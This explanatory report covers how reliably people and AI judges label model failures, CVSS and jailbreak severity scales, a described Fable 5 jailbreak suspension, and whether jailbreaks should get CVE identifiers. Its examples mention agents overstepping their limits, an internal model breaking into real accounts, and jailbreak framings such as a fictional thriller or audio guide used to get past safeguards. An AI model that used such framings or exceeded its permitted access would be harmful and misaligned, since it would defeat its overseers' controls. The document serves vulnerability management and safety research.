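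Researchers can correct for such false alarms by having people check a sample of the flagged responses. If a judge marks an attack as successful on 80 per cent of requests, but only a quarter of those flags are right, the corrected rate is about 20 per cent. After a similar correction for one model, best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least. The correction does not account for harmful responses that the judge missed, which were the main problem with the small judges in Bin Safi's tests.

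### Rare misbehaviour

For misaligned behaviour, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares AI judges with people on whether programming agents overstepped their limits. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa varied enormously with the type of violation:

| Type of violation | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 0.85 |
| Following instructions | 0.37 |
| Interfering with the system environment | −0.01 |
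| Using up resources | −0.02 |

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the scores below zero largely to the rarity of the last two kinds of violation, since kappa falls when one class dominates. That effect is real, but the judge may still be unreliable. Suppose that a person flags ten runs out of 1,000 and the judge flags ten different ones. They agree on 980 runs, or 98 per cent, but not on any of the violations, and kappa is −0.01. For rare behaviour, researchers should therefore report how many violations both raters found, alongside any overall score.

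In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6 per cent of labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.07 because they labelled nearly everything "correct". The paper's preferred measure is an adjusted kappa, which was 0.85. It in effect sets chance agreement at 50 per cent, which makes it less sensitive to a dominant class, but it can't show whether the experts noticed the same errors. An AI system agreed with the experts on 95.7 per cent of labels, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. This isn't evidence that its judgement was better, because a rater who labelled everything "correct" would also have scored well.

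Deception and reward hacking are probably even harder to agree on, because those labels also depend on what information the model had or what the user wanted.

### When judges agree with each other

Running a judge several times reduces random error, but labels on which repeated runs or several judges agree can still be wrong. Bin Safi's reference judge changed its label between repeated calls on 10 to 12 per cent of responses, but these changes largely cancelled out. In one set of 900 responses, its estimate of the compliant share stayed between 16.6 and 17.0 per cent. People who labelled a sample of the same set put the share at about 27 per cent, so the judge's estimates were probably too low, despite being stable.

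Different AI judges can also make the same errors. For some types of harmful request, the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. When three of them mislabeled a response, the fourth usually did as well. They may have learned from similar data to react to alarming language even when the response contained nothing dangerous.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), every pair of AI raters disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of items in a standard collection of safety labels, even when both models came from the same family. Such disagreements help identify cases that a person should check. Agreement between models is harder to interpret. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 when classifying research questions,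 about three times the figure for two human raters, but the study concluded that its classes were too poorly specified for anyone's labels to be reliable.

Some researchers now use agreement between models to design the classes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) has four AI annotators label failed runs, discuss their differences and suggest changes, such as merging two classes, until their average kappa reaches 0.75 or they run out of rounds. This is an easy way to find confusing definitions. But the annotators discuss the cases before the final kappa is calculated, and merging classes can raise kappa without making any label more accurate. People should still label a fresh sample before anyone relies on the result.

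Human labels used to test an AI judge also have to be independent of AI. In Li and colleagues' study, an AI model agreed with the first human annotator on the type of GitHub failure with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the second human. However, the project had used AI suggestions as candidate labels, and the second human worked without them, so the AI may have matched labels that AI had helped to choose.

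### How often do taxonomies report agreement?

Software engineers have often not tested whether people agree on labels. González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, searched three large research libraries for work on the subject and found no more than 25 results.

The share of model-failure taxonomies that report agreement between people is hard to estimate, because studies that measure agreement are easier to find. Of eight schemes for agent failures and AI incidents, six have some figure for it: MAST, the taxonomy of Li and colleagues, and those in *Repair or Resample?*, *The Collaboration Tax*, *Beyond Fault Localization* and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. The other two, CSET and GMF, put more emphasis on review and confidence marks. Six in eight is probably much higher than the share among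 taxonomies in general. Reporting is also uneven for human labels of jailbreaks, as only one of the two collections that Mu used had a published agreement figure.

The six figures also measure different things, including a team's agreement on its own definitions, a newcomer's agreement with earlier labels, decisions to accept a suggested label, and overlap between sets of tags. A taxonomy that scores 0.9 on one measure is not necessarily more reliable than one that scores 0.6 on another.

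### Beside the software figures

The results for model failures cover about the same range as those for software defects:

| What people labelled | Raters | Items | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, by inspectors at a German company | 2 per pair | 99 and 41 | 11 | Kappa 0.66 and 0.82 |
| Mozilla defects, by outsiders | 5 | 675 | 13 | Kappa about 0.3 |
| Agent failures (Li and colleagues) | 2 | 150 | 65 | Kappa 0.65 |
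| Stalled progress (*Repair or Resample?*) | 3 | 536 | Yes or no | Kappa 0.37 |
| Jailbreak success (Mu) | 3 | 400 | 3 | Alpha 0.82 |

These results don't show that model failures are as easy to classify as software defects, because the tasks differed. The German inspectors had to identify what was wrong with the code, while the jailbreak raters only had to judge whether an attack had worked. The software equivalent is judging whether an intruder got in, which people can often do without knowing anything about the flaw. The evidence also differed, since the Mozilla raters had little more than a short written report.

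More importantly, labels for model failures are harder to check than labels for software vulnerabilities. A software fix can expose a wrong label, as it did for some NVD labels, but a model failure seldom comes with a fix that establishes the cause. Raters could therefore agree on the wrong cause for years unless someone reran the model under changed conditions, as Anthropic did after the hacking incidents.

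## Can severity be scored consistently, for software flaws and for jailbreaks?

People who score the same software flaw with CVSS often disagree, and many give it a different score when they rate it again. Much of this inconsistency comes from a few questions that scorers understand poorly. Anthropic drafted a similar scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, after a dispute over one jailbreak led to the suspension of its model Claude Fable 5. The draft came with worked examples but no test of whether different people would reach the same score.

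### How CVSS builds a score

Suppose the online shop lets customers post product reviews and displays them without encoding the text. An attacker posts a review that contains code, which then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. This is called *stored* cross-site scripting because the shop's server stores the malicious text. In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst scores the flaw by answering eight questions, called metrics. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, gives each answer a numerical weight:

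| Metric | Question | Answer for the review page | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does the attack need conditions that the attacker can't control? | No (low) | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must someone else do something? | Yes (required) | 0.62 |
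| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Yes (changed) | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks? | Some (low) | 0.22 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Some (low) | 0.22 |
| Availability | How badly does the attack disrupt the service? | Not at all (none) | 0 |

The analyst, or more often an online calculator, first combines the last three weights:

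ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.39

Because the scope is "changed", the next step is

Impact = 7.52 (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ = 2.73

The first four weights give the ease of attack:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The base score is 1.08 × (2.73 + 2.84) = 6.01, which rounds up to 6.1 under the scoring rules. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

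Two of the eight answers are debatable. The victim only has to open an ordinary page, which some analysts would not call user interaction. The scope is "changed" because the flaw is in the shop's server while the code runs in the visitor's browser, but an analyst could easily miss that. If the scope is "unchanged", the impact is simply 6.42 × ISS and the 1.08 disappears. The possible scores are then:

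| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| User interaction required | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| No user interaction | 6.5 | 7.2 |

Two analysts who agree on every fact about the flaw could therefore score it almost two points apart and put it in different severity levels.

### A survey of 196 users

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 people who used CVSS at work score common types of flaw. Each person scored four of eight cases from written descriptions. The researchers compared the answers with FIRST's published guidance:

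| Metric | Flaw | Answer under the guidance | Users who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | Cross-site scripting through a malicious link | Required | 76% |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% |
| Attack vector | A flaw in Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Scope | Two cases of cross-site scripting | Changed | About 40% |
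| Scope | SQL injection, Chrome and Acrobat | Unchanged | About 60% |

Scope had the worst results. For each flaw, about 60 per cent of users chose "unchanged", whether or not that was correct, so their answers gave almost no information about the flaw. With a 60 to 40 split, two randomly chosen users would agree about 52 per cent of the time, and one participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

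For stored cross-site scripting, 58 per cent of users got user interaction right and about 40 per cent got scope right. If the two answers were unrelated, fewer than a quarter would have got both right.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same cases again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of these participants, 68 per cent changed the severity level of at least one repeated case. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 (43 per cent) changed level. Twenty-seven went up and 24 went down, which looks more like random variation than a change of mind about how dangerous such flaws are.

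These figures probably overstate the problem for an average flaw. Wunder and colleagues picked metrics that experienced users had already called difficult, and for the second round they picked the cases that had caused more disagreement in the first. Two of the four repeated cases were not clearly vulnerabilities. One was a web server that reveals its version number, which helps an attacker look up known flaws but does no damage by itself. In practice, colleagues also check each other's work, and 55 per cent of the participants said this happened always or often. But colleagues at one company may share a reading of "scope" that differs from another company's.

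Users sometimes worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get a low score for a missing precaution. A formula can't prevent this, because users can calculate which answers produce which score.

### Does training help?

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computing students without security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. After the same introductory seminar, the 73 participants had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their short public descriptions. The researchers compared the answers, excluding those for the scope metric, with official ones from the group that develops CVSS.

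Security knowledge helped people score more accurately. On attack complexity, which has only two possible answers, the untrained students were wrong 47 per cent of the time, while the trained students and the professionals were each wrong 35 per cent of the time. On user interaction, both groups of students were wrong 45 per cent of the time and the professionals 28 per cent. Guessing would have been wrong half the time. User interaction was the only metric on which the professionals clearly did better than the trained students.

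Three minutes per flaw is fairly realistic, since users in the later survey reported a median of five minutes in their daily work. Most errors were small, such as "low" instead of "high", and the overall scores were usually close to the official ones. However, the experiment measured accuracy against an official answer, and participants were not randomly assigned to groups, so other differences between students and professionals may have affected the results.

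Wunder and colleagues found that people who had used CVSS for longer did not score more accurately. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30 per cent of the participants had never read it. Many participants misunderstood "availability", which refers to whether the service works; 57 per cent also counted whether users could reach their data. Together, the personal factors the researchers measured explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so rewriting the difficult questions would probably help more than hiring more experienced scorers.

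FIRST has since rewritten both questions that caused trouble with the review page. Version 4, released in November 2023, replaces the scope metric with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems. User interaction now has a middle answer, "passive", for a victim who merely visits an affected page. These changes look sensible, although the added answer gives analysts another boundary to disagree about. Both studies used version 3 or 3.1, so they can't show whether people agree more under version 4.

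### Severity and risk

A company couldn't decide what to fix first from a severity score alone, even if the scoring were perfectly consistent. The base metrics in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* describe qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every user's environment, so the score can't reflect whether criminals are using the flaw or whether the machine is connected to the internet. FIRST tells users not to treat severity as risk, but 59 per cent of the participants in the 2024 study used CVSS to set priorities.

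CVSS has optional metrics for these facts, and version 4 uses worst-case values for any that analysts leave out. CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends filling them in, but only 55 per cent of the 2024 participants used the equivalent version 3.1 metrics at work. The criticism that CVSS ignores context therefore applies more to how people use the system than to the system as a whole, though the design is also at fault if almost half of users skip the optional metrics.

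Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a severity score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions, from "Track" (monitor it) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). A flaw under active attack that gives attackers total control leads to "Act" if the system runs an essential service, but not if it is a disconnected test machine.

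The US government has adopted this approach for its own systems. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 replaced federal agencies' CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC. A 2019 directive had given agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones on internet-facing systems. Under the 2019 directive, the two debatable answers about the review page would have determined whether an agency with the same flaw had a deadline.

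An SSVC decision tree still depends on judgement. Analysts can disagree about how much a system matters, and a flaw that seems unexploited may be under attack without anyone having noticed. Resilient Cyber also points out that the data SSVC needs are incomplete. But disagreements are easy to locate, because two analysts who reach different instructions can compare their four answers directly instead of working back through a formula.

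### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against helping attackers break into computer systems. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) monitored access with a script that evening and recorded the cutoff at 6:59 pm Pacific time.

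The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In a statement that day, Anthropic called this a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that other models could do the same.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the tests behind that claim. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had unblocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards refused as a precaution.

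Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that blocks risky requests, and reported that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

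Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in having the jailbreak judged minor. But outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models, which is directly relevant to how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker. The government and the company had no agreed standard for how much weight to give that comparison.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic had published a draft scale for such cases. Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, covers only help with hacking, so the nerve-agent thriller falls outside it. It has four axes:

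| Axis | Scores nothing or little | Scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
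| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who is already good at hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the user must be at handling language models. If only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to tell which, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

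The analyst adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Similarly, a flaw scores zero in CVSS if it does no harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

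Analysts may use their judgement to raise the calculated level, but not to lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

This rule is a reasonable safeguard against a company that wants to play down a report. But it also prevents anyone from lowering an exaggerated score at the end, so anyone who wants a lower level has to argue for lower scores on the axes, as the CVSS user did with the "physical" attack vector. Two people who agree on all four axes can still assign different levels if only one of them sees a reason to go higher.

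Anthropic argues for the scale because developers have no common way to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments have no common way to decide when to act. It accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect but thinks that even an approximate shared rating would help. It also plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to jailbreaks.

### Log4Shell at two dates

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging program Log4j. According to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*, an attacker could send a program a piece of text that made it fetch malicious code from the attacker's server and run it. Researchers at Alibaba discovered the flaw on 24 November 2021, and it received the maximum CVSS score of 10.

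In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw at two different times, and the severity of the jailbreak changes. If the model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, the jailbreak counts as severe, because the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. If it finds Log4Shell today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains no new capability.

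CVSS rates a flaw, while CJS rates the jailbreak used to find one. Log4Shell's CVSS base score has been 10 since 2021 and still correctly describes what the flaw allows on an unpatched machine, but a CJS level is correct only for a particular date.

The moving baseline makes sense if the aim is to measure how much extra danger a jailbreak creates. A government gains little by suspending a model over something that any attacker can already get elsewhere. But if one company releases a model with similar abilities and weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model count as less severe, even though attackers are better equipped than before.

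It also makes consistency harder to test. If someone scores a jailbreak in March and gives it a lower level in December, the first score may have been careless, or other models may have gained the same capabilities since. To repeat the nine-month test on jailbreaks, researchers would have to give every scorer the same list of tools to compare against. A jailbreak record should include the level, the date and the models the analyst tried. CVSS keeps facts that change in a separate group of metrics, and the jailbreak scale could do the same with capability gain and discoverability.

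### Would two people choose the same level?

The CVSS studies suggest that agreement will depend on how much each axis leaves to opinion. Capability gain has one advantage over "scope", because an analyst can test it by running weaker models on the same task. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, so that demonstration would probably score zero. But analysts would first have to agree on which models count as widely available and how hard to try with each, since a weaker model might succeed only after many prompts.

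Breadth is hard to score consistently because analysts can count tasks differently. If a jailbreak gets a model to write attacks on three similar web forms, one analyst may count three tasks and another may count one. Mann and Christey had the same trouble when they tried to count the flaws in NFS.

Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that pose different risks. Suppose a secret jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponisation and 0 for discoverability. Another scores 2, 1, 1 and 1 on the same measures. Both total 5, but the first helps experts do something severe, while the second is moderately useful and easier to find. The power to raise a level covers some of these cases, but it relies on judgement where the formula is weakest.

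Adding points would make sense if each point on any axis multiplied the danger by the same factor, such as three. Adding points would then be equivalent to multiplying the dangers, which fits the idea that each level is several times worse than the last. But the draft gives no evidence that a point of discoverability increases the danger as much as a point of capability gain. CVSS has a similar weakness. Wunder and colleagues cite critics who say its formula lacks any empirical or theoretical justification.

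Mell (2021), in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion*, suggests another way to set severity scores, since security researchers usually can't measure how much a flaw matters. Mell showed experts two items at a time, asked which was worse and whether it was much worse, and used software to work out scores that fitted the answers. A trial with three experts produced an alternative to the CVSS formula. Because the software chooses which pairs to show, ranking 100 jailbreaks this way would take roughly 600 comparisons instead of all 4,950 possible pairs.

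Replacing arbitrary weights with experts' opinions would show where the experts disagree, although they can also share a mistake. If half of them think a narrow, powerful jailbreak is worse than a broad, weak one and the other half think the opposite, the designers should know before they publish a formula that hides the dispute.

### Who should own the scale?

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because other models could do the same. Under the draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain is always rated CJS-0. The Log4Shell example shows that this rule is defensible, but Anthropic wrote it just after using the same argument to defend its own product.

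Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies still contest the severity of FAR.AI's reports and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A shared severity scale could help outside testers by giving them something to cite, but not if the company also has the final say on the scores.

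Resilient Cyber thinks a scale controlled by AI companies will lack credibility and would prefer that an independent body such as OWASP control it. Software scoring isn't fully independent either, since NIST now usually relies on the severity score from the CNA, which is often the product's supplier. But software suppliers apply a scale that FIRST maintains, while Anthropic and its partners are writing the scale for their own models.

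OWASP has been developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. It covers far more than jailbreaks, including corrupted training data and misaligned agents, but focuses first on the risks of AI agents. Like CVSS, it produces a numerical score and has an online calculator, and it also includes SSVC's decision trees. The project's founding members include people from NIST, CISA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Resilient Cyber article was written by another founding member, who acknowledges the bias.

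Anthropic wants to know what a criminal with an ordinary account could get out of its model, while a company that uses the model needs to know what a jailbreak could do inside its own systems. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls live infrastructure than against a customer service chatbot. The four CJS axes leave out this deployment context, as does a CVSS base score. A company could add it as a separate step, but the experience with CVSS suggests that many would not.

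*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The proposal has wider backing than one from a single company, but the forum's members include the developers whose models it would rate.

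## Should model failures get public identifiers like CVE numbers?

Some model failures should get public identifiers. CVE already covers flaws in the ordinary software around a model, including prompt injections that an application's maker can fix. Jailbreaks are a poor fit for CVE because there is no agreement on what counts as one jailbreak or when a developer has fixed it. A separate list would suit them better if it named each technique once and kept dated test results for every model, but somebody would have to pay to maintain it.

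### What qualifies for a CVE number today

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and violations of a security policy. CVE Numbering Authorities may not assign or refuse a number solely because the product uses AI.

The email assistant that forwards private messages to a stranger is an easy case, because it harms confidentiality. The nerve-agent thriller is harder. The chatbot leaks no secrets, changes no data and keeps running, so the thriller qualifies only if the developer's ban on weapons advice counts as a security policy, and the rules don't settle whether it does.

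They also say that CNAs should not assign a CVE number to a way of getting past a detector unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Applying this rule to jailbreaks would reward vague promises, because a developer that advertised a filter for nerve-agent recipes could get a CVE record when the thriller got through, while one that promised only "robust safeguards" would not.

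The programme has been working on clearer guidance. AI and vulnerability specialists formed a CVE working group on AI in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might decide which AI flaws get CVE numbers if the programme did not, according to its minutes (CVE Program, 2024). The group was drafting a document in January 2025 (CVE Board, 2025). By October it had a draft "playbook" for organisations that release products with AI, but the board was still discussing whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post (CVE Board, 2025).

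The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, and Ma and colleagues' results for AI components also suggest this.

OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to exploitable, important flaws in software that it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, which the company asks people to report through other channels.

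Whether a prompt injection gets a CVE number from OpenAI can therefore depend on where the code runs. If the flaw is in a program on a customer's computer, the customer may need to install an update, and a number helps identify the right one. OpenAI can repair its own servers without the customer doing anything. The CVE rules don't require this distinction, and they include a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. Google had announced "No Action" CVEs by the end of 2024, following a similar initiative by Microsoft.

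Misaligned behaviour may also be ineligible for a CVE number because CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available. The internal research model that broke into real accounts during Anthropic's exercises would therefore not qualify, regardless of its effects on outsiders. The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies doesn't change this, because it concerns software flaws that their models discover. Its terms don't mention jailbreaks.

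### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI models, wants to reserve CVE numbers for applications and *frameworks*, the software that loads and runs models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions to ask before numbering a flaw in a model. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property? Would a number help users of this particular model find and fix the problem, rather than only repeat that all models are open to this kind of attack? NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

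For example, an attacker can often copy a model by sending it a huge number of queries and studying the answers. Nearly any model is open to this attack if an application allows unlimited queries, so the fix is to limit them. NVIDIA compares such attacks to *blind SQL injection*, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one small piece at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that lets outsiders query it.

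Some flaws that look like model flaws come from the file format. Certain model files use pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. Converting the model to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model, so NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the framework.

This argument is convincing for a file of weights (the numbers adjusted in training) that a programmer downloads and builds into a product, though less so for jailbreaks. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is only applying its parameters as trained, but fingerd also ran exactly as its programmer had written it. A flaw is a difference between what a product does and what its makers intended. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, so a jailbreak that gets past those refusals exposes a flaw.

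Separating the model from the application can also be hard. Anthropic sells Claude with its filters and interface as one product, and it responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak by training a new classifier. NVIDIA could fairly call this a repair to the surrounding system. But a customer would still look for the problem under "Fable 5", and the CVE rules refer to products rather than their parts.

NVIDIA asks whether a number would help users, and the answer depends on the flaw. A record that safety training can fail would be useless because this is true of every model, but a record that a certain jailbreak works often on one model and hardly ever on another could help a company choose between them.

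NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger because an attacker planted malicious examples in its training data. The poisoned model is a specific file that users can identify and replace, much like a program with a backdoor, and the CVE rules already let CNAs assign CVE numbers to products that someone has modified to be malicious. Even in this case, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and models come from often works better.

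### What gets numbered, and what vendors will accept

Few CVE records concern AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a team of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and found that some 2,000 (about 1.57 per cent) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software that AI products depend on. Roughly 670 (0.52 per cent of all records) involved attacks on the AI itself.

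These figures measure what CNAs chose to number. If CNAs treat jailbreaks as outside CVE's scope, the share will stay low however many jailbreaks people find. An AI system also assigned the labels, and a small error rate over 128,000 records could considerably change the size of a category of 670.

Before a flaw can get an identifier, someone usually has to report it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and found that 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The share was 8 per cent among companies that provide models and 68 per cent among data science and machine learning platforms.

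Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The policies were much friendlier to some kinds of report than to others:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose data or let someone copy their models, and tend to exclude reports of harm from what the model writes. Yet most of the incidents that Piao and colleagues examined in the AI Incident Database involved unsafe content. The mismatch is striking, even though the database relies on public reports and so probably misses many technical attacks that companies dealt with quietly.

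Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first reason holds when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but not when someone uses its instructions to make a nerve agent. Other vendors said that certain AI flaws were expected behaviour, had no demonstrated security impact or could not be reproduced consistently.

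Many of these policies govern rewards, which a company can reasonably limit to flaws it can fix, so they are a poor guide to what deserves an identifier. Under the CVE rules, CNAs are to assign identifiers whether or not a fix is available. Eight vendors in the survey also separated rewards from reporting, paying nothing for AI reports but offering another channel for them.

### Extending CVE or starting another list

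The main reason to give jailbreaks identifiers is to keep the same jailbreak from going by many names, the problem that led to CVE. A web server flaw once had ten names, and a jailbreak could easily have as many if outside testers, several developers and filter makers all describe it separately. Zafran argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours adding AI standards to established frameworks such as CVE. Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in how customers track flaws.

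Extending CVE would be convenient because security teams already have software that reads its records. But the programme is struggling with the records it has, and most jailbreak records would give those teams no patch to install. CNAs would also have to judge whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous, which might require a chemist rather than a security analyst. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA’s CVE Program and Why it Matters for Zero Trust* describes a possible compromise. The working group has considered how to handle AI flaws that are not cybersecurity flaws, perhaps by changing the database's structure to keep them separate.

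Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, instead propose a new database. They argue that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit fixed code and miss problems that come from training data or a model's behaviour. Their records would have 15 fields, including the model, the root cause, possible mitigations and an "AI-CVE" number. An "AI-CWE" would list types of weakness in four classes:

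1. Checks that let malicious samples into the system.
2. Data handling with too little filtering, so that noise and small alterations get through.
3. Learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead.
4. Missing or inadequate privacy safeguards.

The early taxonomies had similar problems. A malicious sample that gets through because nobody filtered the data fits both of the first two classes, and the third means little more than that an attack works. CWE has also added AI entries and fields for the stages of AI development, so a separate list of AI weaknesses is now less useful than a separate list of individual failures.

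The proposal includes one example record, for an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. A single AI-CVE number covers services from both Google and Amazon. This makes sense for researchers, because the attack method and the remedies are the same for both. But CVE would normally give the services separate numbers if they did not share the faulty code. The record also has only one "status" field, so if Google fixed its service and Amazon did not, neither "patched" nor "unresolved" would be accurate.

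### How many entries is one jailbreak?

Suppose a jailbreak asks for dangerous instructions in the form of a museum audio guide. Aster Large and Aster Small are models from one developer, and Birch comes from another. A tester tries the same prompt 100 times on each, then repeats the test on Aster Large after an update:

| Model | Successes at first | Successes after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Aster Large | 40 | 0 |
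| Aster Small | 12 | No update |
| Birch | 3 | No update |

Under different rules, this could be anything from no entries to three:

| How the list treats the jailbreak | Entries |
|---|---|
| It is a safety problem, not a security vulnerability | 0 |
| It exploits a limitation that all language models share | 1 |
| The two Aster models share a faulty filter, and Birch has its own | 2 |
| The three models have separate faults, or nobody outside knows | 3 |

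The first answer follows OpenAI's policy. The others extend CVE's counting rules from code to models. Those rules favour separate numbers when a CNA is unsure whether products share faulty code. An outsider can't see whether the Aster models use the same filter, so a CNA would probably start with three entries and merge two of them if the developer confirmed that they do. The total would then depend partly on how much the developer chose to reveal.

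A single entry for a limitation that all models share would be too broad, because it would also cover the thriller jailbreak and most others. Three entries would hide that the same prompt works everywhere, and anyone counting entries would count one discovery three times.

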